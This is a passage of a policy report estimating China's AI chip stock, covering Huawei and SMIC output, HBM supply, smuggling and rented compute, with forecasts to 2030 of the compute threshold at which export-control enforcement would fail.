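Outside checks cover only the finished model, so a good score does not prove which chips the developer used. The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE ranked Xing4.1-Preview third for coding and joint third for multi-step tasks, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), a Chinese news story. It scored 10 points above a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in coding.

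The other claims are weaker. ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 없어도 된다"…中 지푸AI, 화웨이 칩만으로 '두뇌' 만들었다* (2026) reports that Zhipu said it trained GLM-Image entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore, Huawei's software framework, but an image generator is a much weaker test than a large language model. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claimed by far the most chips, but Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* does not name their type. They would be equivalent to 40,000 H100e if they were all 910Cs, or about 16,000 if they were all older 910Bs. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reported that a growing number of Chinese laboratories were experimenting with domestic chips for earlier phases of training.

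Larger attempts are under way. China Telecom says it is training trillion-parameter models on Ascend chips. Alibaba says it is training its next models on chips from its chip unit, T-Head, and expects most later models to rely wholly on domestic chips, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*. T-Head had made only about 70,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek and its closest Chinese rivals still train largely on Nvidia chips.

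### The largest clusters and their owners

DeepSeek reportedly plans to use at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, the largest known planned deployment of Chinese chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relied on people familiar with the matter, and neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had confirmed the plan when Hardwareluxx covered it in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

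The cluster would provide about 81,000 H100e, but it should not count as training capacity yet because DeepSeek wants the chips for running its models and has no current plan to train on them. Huawei designed the 950DT for both uses. Outlook Business also reports that delivery could take more than a year, because memory shortages may limit Huawei to the low hundreds of thousands of 950DTs in 2026. DeepSeek's order is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year.

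The other large clusters have very different owners. China Telecom is state-owned and took its 8,192 chips from a larger production cluster. Meituan is a private company that runs a delivery business. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, has finished a data centre for Chinese-made chips, and Huawei runs its own site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

Most Ascends sit in much smaller groups. Wang said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to more than 370 customers. If each system holds 384 chips, the average customer has about 1,000 chips, worth roughly 830 H100e. Some buyers are large, but Wang did not break the shipments down.

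### How much one developer could gather

Nobody has published an estimate of the share of the pool that one developer could gather, but the evidence above allows a rough one. A large run works best on one type of chip, because faster chips have to wait for slower ones. The 910C was the largest type in the pool at the end of 2025, at about 499,000 H100e, or 27% of the total in China, which is a practical ceiling for a run on uniform hardware. Smuggled chips together total almost as much, but they are of mixed types, and many reached China in orders of a few hundred.

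Two guesses then bring the ceiling down to one developer's share:

- If the largest owner held 20% of the 910Cs and could spare half of them from serving users, it would have 50,000 H100e, or 3% of the pool.
- If it held 10% and could spare a quarter, it would have about 12,000, or 0.7%.
- If it held 30% and could spare three quarters, it would have 112,000, or 6%.

Actual and planned clusters fall roughly in this range. The last column below shows what each group of chips could do in 90 days at 34% utilisation, not what its owner has done with it.

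| Chips | H100e | Share of the pool at end of 2025 | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom's 8,192 910Cs | 6,600 | 0.4% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Meituan's 50,000 chips, if all were 910Cs | 40,000 | 2.2% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| The middle guess above | 50,000 | 3% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs | 81,000 | 4.4% | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Half of all 910Cs made by the end of 2025 | 250,000 | 14% | 6.6 × 10²⁶ |

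DeepSeek's share is overstated because the chips will arrive after the pool has grown. It is 2.8% of a pool of about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2026. The FLOP figures are also optimistic for the bigger clusters, because the 34% comes from a team that used about 1,000 chips. At the 12% that team started with, the middle guess falls to about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Reaching the share in the last row would probably require the Chinese government to order owners to give up their chips. Moving the chips would mean building a site with enough power, and their current serving work would have to stop or move to other chips. Beijing could do this for one model it considered vital, so 14% is a plausible upper limit for a national effort. For a company acting alone, 1% to 6% is a better range.

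Rented chips abroad are easier to gather for a large training run than chips in China, because data centre companies have already assembled them into large clusters with fast links. The White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented chips in Thailand, which would be an example. Rented chips make up 36% of the compute available to Chinese developers, but for this reason cutting off rentals would remove a larger share of their training capacity.

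## Forecasting the pool to 2030

The stock of chips in China grows each year by the chips that Chinese firms make, import under licence or smuggle in, and shrinks as old chips fail. If S is the stock at the end of year t, in H100e, then

S(t) = (1 − δ) × S(t−1) + C + L + M

where δ is the share of chips that owners retire in a year, C is Chinese-made chips, L is licensed imports and M is smuggled chips. The unconditioned pool is S plus the rented compute that enforcement misses, (1 − e) × R, as before. Most of the work goes into C, because by 2028 Chinese factories should add more compute each year than legal imports and smuggling together.

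Even if owners scrapped every chip installed before 2026 by the end of 2030, the central forecast below would fall by only 7%. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, so a five-year-old chip has about an eleventh of the speed of a new one. An American company might scrap the old chip to free up power and space, but a Chinese company that can't buy the new one has good reason to keep it. The 5% a year used earlier to illustrate failures is therefore a reasonable guess for δ.

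### Chinese memory and Huawei's output to 2028

Epoch AI forecasts Huawei's output from the supply of Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei's share of that memory will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 because Cambricon, Alibaba and others will compete for it. It also assumes that XMC will produce a tenth as much as CXMT and sell all of it to Huawei.

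The table extends the earlier calculation for 2026, with the same five-month delay and steady growth in capacity.

| Chips finished in | CXMT wafers used | Huawei's share of CXMT | Huawei's wafers, including XMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100,000 | 75% | 85,000 |
| 2027 | 385,000 | 70% | 308,000 |
| 2028 | 726,000 | 65% | 545,000 |

In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's output with Chinese memory rises about eightfold, from 121,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Its wafer supply grows 6.4-fold over the same period, and better yields and newer chips account for the remaining factor of 1.3. Scaling by wafers alone gives about 450,000 H100e for 2027. The timing correction shrinks as the ramp-up slows. Multiplying year-end monthly capacity by twelve would overstate supply by a factor of more than three in 2026, but by a factor of about 1.7 in 2028.

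One million H100e would be about 1% of Nvidia's 2028 output, which Epoch AI puts at nearly 100 million. The one million figure excludes chips with slower memory and chips from other Chinese designers, so it is not a forecast of China's total output.

- Slower memory: Huawei will deliver a successor to the 950PR, the 960PR, in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times. If the new chip also avoids HBM and Huawei keeps making 750,000 of these chips a year, they add about 0.45 million H100e in 2027 and 0.76 million in 2028. Epoch AI is more doubtful, since the memory speeds on Huawei's roadmap don't suggest that it plans to rely on slower memory.
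- Other designers: they get the 35% of CXMT's memory that Huawei doesn't get in 2028. At the same compute per gigabyte, that makes about 0.47 million H100e. The figure for 2027 is 0.17 million.

All Chinese makers together would then produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2027 and 2.2 million in 2028. Output in 2027 would be no higher than in 2026, because Huawei will have used up the stockpile of foreign memory that supplied about 344,000 H100e in 2026. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said in an interview for *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) that Chinese chipmakers could start to keep up with demand in 2027, but 2028 is more likely on these numbers.

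### Smuggled memory

Smuggled HBM could raise these totals quickly because Huawei has logic dies to spare. Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply, which would raise its output to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI calls implausible.

If $40 billion buys enough memory for 10 million H100e, $1 billion buys enough for about 250,000. It would buy much less at the grey-market prices of autumn 2026, which were several times higher. The smuggled HBM in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate was enough for only 40,000 H100e.

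### Why the limit moves from memory to logic

Epoch AI calculates the compute gap between Nvidia and Huawei by multiplying the ratio of their working HBM by the ratio of the compute they pair with each gigabyte. The comparison covers only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Working HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
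| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Chinese memory production grows fast enough to close most of the memory gap, while Nvidia moves to chips that do far more arithmetic per gigabyte, partly because HBM is scarce for Nvidia too. The 9× ratio depends on the Rubin Ultra, a chip that Nvidia has not finished designing. Reports of its memory range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. More memory per chip would lower the ratio, but Nvidia could then make fewer chips from the same HBM supply.

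Huawei could copy Nvidia by putting less memory beside each unit of compute, but it would then need more logic dies, which come mainly from SMIC. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they expect Huawei to open its own factories. They calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 4 million H100e. Its actual output is less than a quarter of that.

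We can work out how long SMIC's surplus will last from the number of wafers needed to make Ascend 950s. If 48% of the dies work and 80% of packages succeed, one wafer produces 27 chips, or 13.6 H100e. Making a million H100e a year would therefore take about 6,100 wafers a month. SMIC's next process, which fits about 20% more transistors in the same area, would cut that to about 5,100.

Making the 2.2 million H100e forecast for 2028 would take about 13,000 logic wafers a month, a sixth of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2027. In an Epoch AI scenario, China makes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times the 2026 level. By a rough calculation, Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would take 61,000 to 92,000 logic wafers a month, roughly all of SMIC's 2027 advanced capacity, which also has to supply phone chips.

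Epoch AI calls the 2030 figure a scenario. It assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications are unpublished, and that the chip has eight times the speed of the 950 and 384 gigabytes of memory. Even so, the figure is only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028.

A more cautious 2030 forecast assumes half as much memory as the optimistic one. Epoch AI considers it reasonable for CXMT's HBM capacity to grow tenfold from the end of 2026, to 300,000 wafers a month. Halving the optimistic result gives 6 to 9 million H100e. The low end is the better central estimate for all Chinese chipmakers combined, because Huawei will probably still be making some older chips and its rivals' chips are slower.

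Morgan Stanley's estimate of the Chinese market is a rough check on this. The bank thinks the market could reach 646 billion yuan (about $97 billion) by 2030, according to The Straits Times. That would buy 3.9 million H100e at $25,000 each, or 6 million at $16,000. Prices per unit of compute have been falling, so the central figure fits the bank's forecast.

### Huawei's roadmap and stacked logic

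In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The 970 is due at the end of 2028 and the 980 in 2029. The Straits Times reports that each generation will have roughly twice the computing power of the one before, which would take Huawei from 0.5 H100e per chip in 2026 to about 4 by the end of the decade. The 970 would be Huawei's first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

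These dates are a poor guide to total output. The 970 would have four times the compute of the 950 but only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre, so each chip would need about 3.3 times as much silicon, spread over more dies per package. Huawei would therefore get only about 20% more compute from each logic wafer. Doubling Huawei's output in a forecast with each new chip means assuming that SMIC's wafer output and CXMT's memory output double as well.

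Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking two layers can almost double the number of transistors per square millimetre without denser printing. Huawei is starting with phone chips. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports the company's claim that its first stacked phone chip is in mass production and has 53.5% more transistors per unit of area.

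AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and run hotter. Epoch AI compares a 137 mm² phone die with an 800 mm² AI die. At a defect density where 70% of the phone dies work, only 12% of the AI dies do. If two untested dies are stacked, both must work, so the yields fall to about 49% and 1%. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid much of that loss, but bonding can also fail.

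The first Ascend with stacked logic, the 990, is due in 2030, so it will add little to the pool before 2031. After that, stacking could improve speed and let Huawei fit more compute beside its scarce memory. But each layer needs its own silicon, so stacking would not reduce the number of logic wafers needed. If SMIC's wafers are the limit by then, stacking would improve individual chips more than it would increase China's total compute. Nvidia is also due to start stacking logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

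### What earlier forecasts got right

Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can be compared with later estimates, although there is no official count and 2026 is not quite over. The figures below are numbers of chips.

| Forecast | Year forecast | Chips forecast | Later estimate by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | 800,000 |
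| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, without more foreign HBM | 2026 | under 1 million | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 1.5 million |

Most forecasters underestimated how many chips Huawei would make in 2025. McGuire described 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, and it became the usual estimate. He also attributed to SemiAnalysis a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. This looks like a mix-up, because Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave 250,000 to 300,000 as the number Huawei could make in 2026 with CXMT's memory. Their accurate forecast for 2025 is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI drew on their work for its own estimate.

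The errors are smaller when measured in H100e. McGuire's median case for 2026, half 910Cs and half 950s, comes to about 650,000 H100e, and his high case to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's estimate is between the two, at 884,000. His predictions of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's were closer still. He predicted under 3% in the median case and about 4% in the high case, and Epoch AI estimates just under 4%. For 2027, he expected Huawei to make 1 to 2 million H100e and its output to fall to 1% or 2% of Nvidia's.

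Forecasts of Chinese memory production have also risen. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make 490,000 memory wafers a month in 2030. The newer SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses imply about 500,000 a month in 2028. This increase is the strongest reason to think the central forecast for 2030 may be too low.

Forecasts of imports have instead been too high. McGuire set out a scenario, not a prediction, in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. Known licensed sales in the quarter to October were worth about as much as 100,000 H200s. ServerNews reports that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in an earlier quarter. McGuire's scenario shows how much a policy change in Washington or Beijing can move the total.

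### Meeting China's demand with a small share of the world's chips

Beijing's draft plan for a $295 billion national network of AI data centres calls for 80% of the chips to be Chinese-made, but limits on chip production could disrupt its 2028 timeline (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). A forecast that Chinese firms will supply 80% to 90% of their home market by 2028 could be right even if China makes only 2% of the world's AI compute, because the forecast is about the share of the Chinese market, not of world production.

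Suppose Chinese firms make 2.2 million H100e in 2028, licensed imports add 0.1 million and smugglers bring in 0.65 million. Chinese firms would then supply 75% of the compute added in China, or 96% if smuggled chips are left out, as they probably are in official statistics. The Chinese-made chips would equal about 2% of Nvidia's output of nearly 100 million H100e.

China's measured self-sufficiency in chips can also rise without any increase in production. If Washington or Beijing stops legal imports, Chinese-made chips will account for a larger share of China's purchases. Eric Xu of Huawei says that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, ServerNews reports, even though Huawei can't meet demand there. A market share calculated from sales leaves out the chips that customers wanted but couldn't buy.

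### Imports, smuggling and rented compute

Licensed imports depend almost entirely on political decisions, so past sales are a poor guide to future ones. The possible outcomes are a continued halt, small shipments of older chips, or a reopening. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* refers to US approvals for nearly 900,000 AI chips, far more than the known deliveries. If Beijing let the chips in and Nvidia resumed shipments, imports could reach a million H100e a year.

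It is better to forecast smuggling by the number of chips and then convert to compute, since each new generation is faster. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a smuggler who moves the same number of new chips every year delivers about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. ChinaTalk estimated that 312,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025. If enforcement halved the number of chips in 2026 and the number then stayed constant, smuggled compute would be about 250,000 H100e in 2026, 650,000 in 2028 and 1.7 million in 2030.

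Most forecasts of rented compute predate the US rule of November 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that IFP expected Chinese firms to rent 2.8 million H100e abroad by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that SemiAnalysis had expected the data centre power that large Chinese cloud companies lease abroad to double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029. Without the rule, growth of about 40% a year after 2027 would bring the total to 4 million H100e in 2028 and 8 million in 2030. How much of this compute Chinese firms can still rent under the rule depends on enforcement, the most uncertain input in the forecast for 2028.

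IFP's figures also remove the earlier doubt about ChinaTalk's count of rented chips. IFP's 24% share applies to the 2026 total of 4.6 million H100e, not the smaller 2025 stock. That gives about 1.1 million rented H100e, close to ChinaTalk's median.

### Checking the starting point

ChinaTalk counted 1.82 million H100e in China at the end of 2025. If 5% of these are retired and 2026 adds 1.1 million Chinese-made, about 130,000 licensed and 250,000 smuggled H100e, the pool will reach about 3.2 million at the end of 2026.

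An official figure supports the central forecast. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) quotes Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a Chinese government research centre, who put the country's AI compute at 2,592 exaFLOPS (2.592 million petaFLOPS) at the end of September. If this counts 16-bit operations, the reading that best fitted the 2025 figure, it equals 2.6 million H100e, up by 1 million in nine months. The forecast adds compute at almost the same rate.

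Other recent counts are higher than the 3.2 million H100e used as the starting point here. IFP's 2026 figures leave 3.6 million H100e in China after subtracting rented chips. ChinaTalk now estimates that rented compute is roughly a fifth of China's total, with about 1.2 million H100e of it in large clusters. If those clusters hold nearly all the rented compute, the total would be about 6 million H100e, with 4.8 million in China. Starting from 4.8 million would raise the central forecast for 2030 by only about 1.3 million H100e, or 7%, because most of the chips in the 2030 pool have not been made yet.

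IFP's forecast for 2027 matches this report's estimate of Chinese-made chips. IFP forecasts 8.8 million H100e in total, about 65% of it on US-designed chips, which leaves about 3.1 million on Chinese designs. This report's estimate is also 3.1 million, with 0.9 million made through 2025 and 1.1 million in each of 2026 and 2027. IFP expects far more foreign chips in China than the central forecast does, probably because it made its forecast before Nvidia stopped licensed shipments.

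### Three scenarios

All three scenarios start from the same 2025 stock and assume that 5% of chips are retired each year. In the low case, Huawei's 950DTs slip into 2027 and China's memory expansion runs a year late. In the central case, Chinese output follows the estimates above, and output in 2029 is 3.6 million H100e, the geometric mean of the 2028 and 2030 figures. The high case uses McGuire's high figure of 2 million H100e for 2027 and the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030. It also adds $4 billion of smuggled HBM in 2028, enough for 1 million H100e. All figures are in millions of H100e unless marked otherwise.

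| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips, 2028 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Chinese-made chips, 2030 | 3.6 | 6 | 15 |
| Smuggled chips, 2028 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Smuggled chips, 2030 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Licensed imports, each year from 2027 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rented compute that enforcement stops | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| All chips in China, end of 2028 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 12 |
| Rented compute still available, end of 2028 | 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 |
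| Unconditioned pool, end of 2028 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15 |
| All chips in China, end of 2030 | 10 | 19 | 40 |
| Rented compute still available, end of 2030 | 1.6 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Unconditioned pool, end of 2030 | 12 | 23 | 46 |

The high case for 2030 would need about 77,000 logic wafers a month, so it also assumes that SMIC and Huawei expand their factories well beyond the capacity forecast for 2027. The official Chinese forecast is closest to the low case. Liu expects nearly 10,000 exaFLOPS by 2030, or about 10 million H100e in 16-bit terms, with 85% of it used to run models. That would leave 1.5 million H100e for training in all of China.

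The pool grows in every scenario, but its share of the world total falls. Nvidia's forecast output would bring the world stock to about 190 million H100e by the end of 2028, even without new chips from other companies. The pool would be about 5% of that in the central case and 8% in the high case, compared with 14% at the end of 2025 when rented chips are included.

Some of the signs that would separate these scenarios should appear in 2027:

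- Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% in 2026. A price cut, or deliveries of several hundred thousand 950DTs in the first half of 2027, would mean that Chinese HBM is arriving on schedule. If the 960DT launches on time but few customers receive it, the low case is more likely.
- CoAsia and Faraday, the distributors suspected of smuggling HBM, publish their revenue every month. A jump like the one in early 2025 would point towards the high case.
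- The US licence deadline for data centres already renting to Chinese firms is 17 February 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Moonshot, who said that its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. A gap that long would suggest that enforcement works, while a steady flow of large models would suggest that it leaks or that domestic chips have filled the gap.
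- DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to people who spoke to Hindustan Times. A successful run would not add any chips to the pool, but it would raise the share that developers can use for training. Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long runs.
- Satellite images show how quickly large sites grow. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's flagship site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment and expect it to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Faster construction there would be an early sign that Huawei expects more chips than the central case allows.

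## How large the pool must be before enforcement fails

Whether the forecast pool is enough to defeat a safeguards condition depends on what a developer wants to train. Enforcement fails when one developer can reach a stated capability using only the unconditioned pool. The enforcement threshold is the pool size at which this becomes possible:

P* = C / (p × u × t × f)

A training run uses C / (p × u × t) chips, and dividing that number by f gives the size of the pool. C is the FLOP of the run, and f is the share of the pool that one developer can gather. As before, p is peak speed (989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for an H100), u is utilisation, and t is time in seconds.

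### A run the size of Grok 4

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, one H100e performs 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so a run of that size would need about 167,000 H100e for 100 days. If one developer can gather 10% of the pool, the threshold is a pool of 1.7 million H100e.

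China held about 1.8 million at the end of 2025, 9% more than that. The margin is too small to be conclusive, and the 10% share is generous. The earlier estimate was 1% to 6% for a company acting alone and 14% for a national effort. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Chips for the run, H100e | Pool needed, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 167,000 | 1.7 million |
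| One developer gathers 3% | 167,000 | 5.6 million |
| One developer gathers 6% | 167,000 | 2.8 million |
| One developer gathers 14% | 167,000 | 1.2 million |
| Utilisation of 12% | 488,000 | 4.9 million |
| Utilisation of 57% | 103,000 | 1.0 million |
| Run of 270 days | 62,000 | 0.6 million |
| Run the size of GPT-5's, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 22,000 | 0.2 million |

The 57% comes from a second estimate of the same run. Epoch AI calculates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about 102,500 H100s for 100 days, which implies that xAI got 57% of the chips' peak speed. Both numbers depend on vague public statements by xAI. Even 35% is optimistic for Chinese developers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s.

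Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, uses chips even less efficiently because the model spends much of the time writing answers. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for it. If half of a Grok-sized run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would need about 376,000 H100e instead of 167,000.

A developer that cannot buy more chips can train on a smaller cluster for up to about nine months, though it would release the model later and face more interruptions from failed chips. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs beyond about nine months are uneconomical.

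Errors in several inputs multiply. If one owner can bring together 3% of the pool and run it at 12% utilisation, the threshold is 16 million H100e, which the central forecast does not reach until 2030. If the owner can bring together 14% and run it at 57% utilisation for 270 days, the threshold is about 270,000 H100e, which China passed years ago. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 60 for the same training run, and most of that difference comes from the owner's share of the pool and the utilisation.

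### Adding the compute for experiments

Before a final training run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on R&D compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai (Zhipu).

Developers pay for chips by the hour, so these shares convert directly into chip time. A Grok-sized run uses 16.7 million chip-days. If that is the year's only final run, the developer needs the following number of chips working all year:

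- At MiniMax's share, 203,000 H100e, for a threshold of 2.0 million.
- At Z.ai's share, 372,000 H100e, for a threshold of 3.7 million.
- At OpenAI's share, 477,000 H100e, for a threshold of 4.8 million.

These thresholds assume that one developer gathers 10% of the pool, which is too strict for experiments because they don't need one large site or one type of chip. A developer can run them on old 910Bs and small batches of smuggled H100s. If it can gather 20% of the pool for experiments, Z.ai's share gives a threshold of 1.9 million, only slightly above the 1.7 million for the final run alone. A developer that copies proven methods can also skip some experiments. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

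The amount of compute that leading American developers use gives a separate measure of what frontier work requires. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, almost as much as China's entire stock. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had the least of the five companies studied, at 615,000 H100e, or a third of China's stock. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users, which a developer that only trained models would not need to do.

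### Matching the frontier or reaching a fixed capability

A developer may want to match the best model of its day, or it may want one particular capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, which is as dangerous in 2028 as in 2025. The pool of chips needed for the first aim grows over time, while the pool needed for the second shrinks.

The pool needed to match the frontier grows with the size of the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate and notes that, if it continued to 2030, the largest runs would use about 3,000 times more compute than today's. In the central forecast, China's stock of chips grows about tenfold between 2025 and 2030.

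The pool needed to reach a fixed capability shrinks as algorithms improve, but estimates of the rate differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, collects estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year.

The table applies these rates to a capability that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Every row after 2025 is a scenario. Epoch AI's table of model scores, described below, has no FLOP figure for any closed 2026 model. All rows assume 35% utilisation, 100 days and a 10% share. Pool sizes are in H100e.

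| Year | Frontier run, FLOP, growing 5× a year | Pool needed to match the frontier | Pool needed for the 2025 capability, falling 3× a year | Pool needed for the 2025 capability, falling 60× a year | Chips in China, central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.8 million |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 8.4 million | 560,000 | 28,000 | 3.2 million |
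| 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 42 million | 190,000 | 460 | 4.6 million |
| 2028 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 210 million | 62,000 | 8 | 7.4 million |

The figures in the last two rows for matching the frontier are probably too high. A pool of 210 million H100e would exceed the forecast world stock in 2028. The five leading developers together used about 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute cannot grow faster than chip production for long. Epoch AI expects its growth to follow total chip production once they hold a much larger share.

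Even if frontier runs grow only as fast as Nvidia's forecast output, about 2.1 times a year, the pool needed in 2028 is about 15 million H100e, twice the forecast pool. China's stock grows about 1.6 times a year in the central case, so it falls further behind the threshold whenever frontier runs grow faster than that.

Individual training runs do not follow the trend closely, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although the company's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Defining the frontier by the largest run will therefore sometimes overstate the compute needed to train the best model.

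For the fixed capability, the conclusion holds at almost any rate of improvement. If a company can gather only 3% of the pool and the improvement is only twofold a year, its threshold falls from 5.6 million H100e in 2025 to 2.8 million in 2026, below the central forecast of 3.2 million for the end of that year.

The column for 60 times a year ends with eight chips, which suggests that nobody can sustain that rate across all of a model's abilities. *The Closing Window* points out that compute-based governance would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. At a threefold improvement each year, training would reach the point where one H100 could complete a Grok-sized run in 100 days after about 11 years. At a sixtyfold improvement each year, it would reach that point in less than three years.

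### How well anyone knows the rate of algorithmic progress

Three times a year is close to the best-known measurement, 2.83 times, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, the compute needed halves every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions what that number means, arguing that many improvements save more compute in larger runs. The compute behind notable models also grew about 4.1 times a year over the same period, so gains from scale would look like gains over time. By the paper's extrapolation, two such changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from older networks to Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data.

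If that is right, a developer limited to small runs would benefit less than the 2.83 figure suggests, and the threshold for a fixed capability would fall more slowly for the developers that controls are meant to hold back. But the calculation for 3% of the pool shows that even a rate of two would delay the crossing only by months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure progress directly by finding pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less compute. Its estimates of the yearly gain in capability at a fixed compute budget ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 of the paper's units, with a median of about 0.4. The paper also warns against careless use of the method, since annualising a fivefold difference between two models released a month apart gives an apparent improvement of 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year.

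### How long a shortage of compute delays a developer

A threshold gives a yes or no for a given date. Policymakers often need to know the lag, the time by which a developer with less compute trails the frontier. Suppose a developer can devote K times less compute to a run than the leader can. After T years, its compute has grown by a factor of g^T, where g is its yearly growth, and the compute needed for the leader's original capability has fallen by a factor of a^T, where a is the yearly algorithmic gain. The developer catches up with that capability when the two factors multiplied together equal K, so

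lag = ln K / ln (g × a)

Huawei's output in 2026 is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. With K = 25, g = 5 and a = 3, the lag is ln 25 / ln 15, or 1.2 years. Comparing companies gives a similar ratio. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 23 times the $216 million Z.ai spent in the year to mid-2025.

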